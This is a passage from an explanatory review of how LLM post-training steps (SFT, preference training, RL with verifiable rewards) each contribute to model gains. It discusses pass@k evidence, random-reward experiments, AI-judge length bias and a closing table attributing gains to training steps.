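pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose training raises a model's success rate on a problem from 10% to 90%. Pass@1 rises by 80 percentage points, but pass@32, the chance that at least one of 32 attempts succeeds, was already 97% and can rise by only about 3 points. The model could solve the problem before training, but not reliably.

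According to Clay and colleagues' summary of *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025), models trained with RLVR did better than their base models when given few attempts, but the base models caught up as the number of attempts grew. On this view, the models gained the ability in pretraining, and RL made them use it more reliably.

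Rufus-Air's coding stage shows a milder version of the same pattern. Pass@1 on LiveCodeBench rose by 7.3 points and pass@8 by 2.3.

Bansal and colleagues think the pattern depends on what comes before RL. In their experiments, SFT raised pass@32 considerably and the RL that followed lowered it slightly. When they applied RL directly to the pretrained model, both pass@1 and pass@32 rose. They suggest that SFT had already shown the model solutions to the same problems, which left little for it to discover during RL. The rise in pass@32 from direct RL weakens the claim that RL can only make a model more reliable. But Yue and colleagues' argument is about what happens as the number of attempts grows, and these experiments stopped at 32, so the base model might still have caught up beyond that point.

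Clay and colleagues used RL to train a model on one competition problem, which it initially solved in 3.9% of attempts. Rewarding correct final answers raised this to 10.2%, and giving partial credit for five steps of a known solution raised it to 92.2%. RL can do more with a more informative reward, but much of the new information came from the people who broke the solution into steps. A version they had trained to avoid the right answer never reached it, even with partial credit.

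The same researchers tested whether a gain after RL has to come from the reward. Earlier work had found that random rewards could raise the mathematics scores of some Qwen models. Clay and colleagues reproduced this with 100 mathematics prompts, but with 10,000 varied prompts the model barely improved on one mathematics test and got worse on another. Training Olmo 3 with random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts lowered its GSM8K score from 86% to about 32%.

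One proposed explanation for why random rewards can raise scores is that a model writes its most likely answers most often, so those answers receive the most rewards. If they are correct, training on a narrow set of prompts can make the model more accurate by accident. A higher score after RL is therefore weak evidence that the reward taught the model anything, unless researchers also test a random reward.

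RL raises pass@1, the probability that a single attempt is correct, which is what matters to someone who asks a question once. Before RL, the model may already have been able to find the answer in one of a hundred attempts. A training step can therefore cause most of the improvement that users notice without being the source of the underlying ability.

### Why the steps remain hard to separate

Much current SFT data comes from models that have already been through RL. Rufus-Air's nine million SFT examples include responses from DeepSeek-R1, several Qwen models and OpenAI's open models. Olmo 3 Instruct's developers replaced responses from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with responses from GPT-4.1. A model that imitates these responses can pick up behaviour that RL produced in another model, but its developer will record the gain under SFT. This problem was much smaller for InstructGPT in 2022, because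 OpenAI's labelers wrote its demonstrations.

The steps also use different amounts and kinds of data. Rufus-Air's SFT loss covered 27 billion tokens per pass through the data, more than GPT-2's entire training set, while its instruction-following stage used about 27,000 prompts. If the second stage improves conversations, the cause could be RL, the new conversations, or both. Telling them apart would require running SFT on the same conversations.

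Even the line between the two methods is less sharp than their names suggest. Jiang and colleagues show that SFT can be written as a form of RL in which a response y to a request x earns the reward

r(x, y) = 1 / π(y | x) if y is the demonstration, and 0 otherwise

where π(y | x) is the probability the model gives to the response. The model would write the demonstration with probability π, and multiplying by 1/π cancels this, so the average update is the same as in ordinary SFT.

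AI judges add another difficulty. A Claude model judged Rufus-Air's Arena-Hard replies, and AI judges also score AlpacaEval and MultiChallenge. Ettinger and colleagues found that their own GPT judge tended to prefer longer responses, so they limited the length difference within each chat pair to 100 tokens. If the judges used in training and testing favor the same traits, such as length, the score can rise by more than the replies improve for users.

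Most tests also evaluate one reply at a time, so they miss changes in variety. According to *RLHF Deciphered*, RLHF models tend to have low entropy, which means they concentrate probability on fewer responses. A user who wants one good answer may not notice, but someone who asks for ten different story ideas probably will. Low entropy doesn't always mean a model can solve fewer problems. In Olmo 3, DPO lowered entropy and still raised pass@k on AIME, at least up to 32 attempts.

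Most developers don't publish enough for others to repeat these comparisons. Chang and colleagues complain that even reports on open models often leave out details another team would need. Outsiders usually can't test the intermediate versions of commercial assistants. The open pipelines may not be a good guide to these assistants either, since a company with millions of users can collect far more human feedback than Olmo 3 or Rufus-Air used.

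### The best-supported cause of each gain

The table combines these results with the experiments from earlier sections. For each gain, it lists the training step with the best evidence, though other steps might also produce that gain.

| Gain | Best-supported cause | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More factual knowledge | Pretraining | Strong. After the same instruction tuning, LLaMA made up far fewer answers than GPT-2. |
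| Answering a request instead of continuing it | Instruction tuning | Strong. The change appears without any preference training, though prompts and mid-training can produce part of it. |
| Replies that judges prefer | Preference training, after instruction tuning | Strong that it helps. The size is uncertain because judges also reward style and length. |
| Following exact constraints | Instruction tuning, then RL that rewards meeting constraints | Strong. Tülu 3, Olmo 3 and Rufus-Air all improved after such RL. |
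| Using earlier messages in a conversation | RL on long conversations with a list of requirements | Moderate. The gain in Rufus-Air was large, but it comes from one pipeline and one order of training. |
| Solving mathematics problems at the first attempt | RLVR, building on pretraining and often SFT or DPO | Strong that RLVR helps. Its share depends on the order and the data. |
| Fewer made-up details when summarising a given text | Instruction tuning | Moderate. InstructGPT's SFT version did best, perhaps because its replies were short. |
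| More truthful answers to misleading questions | Preference training | Weak. InstructGPT's automatic scores exaggerated the gain. |
| Knowing when to ask what the user meant | None of the usual steps | Weak. DPO made the timing of questions worse in small models from 2023. |
| More consistent choices between gambles | SFT on worked reasoning | Weak. Researchers inferred it from the lack of a clear effect of later steps. |
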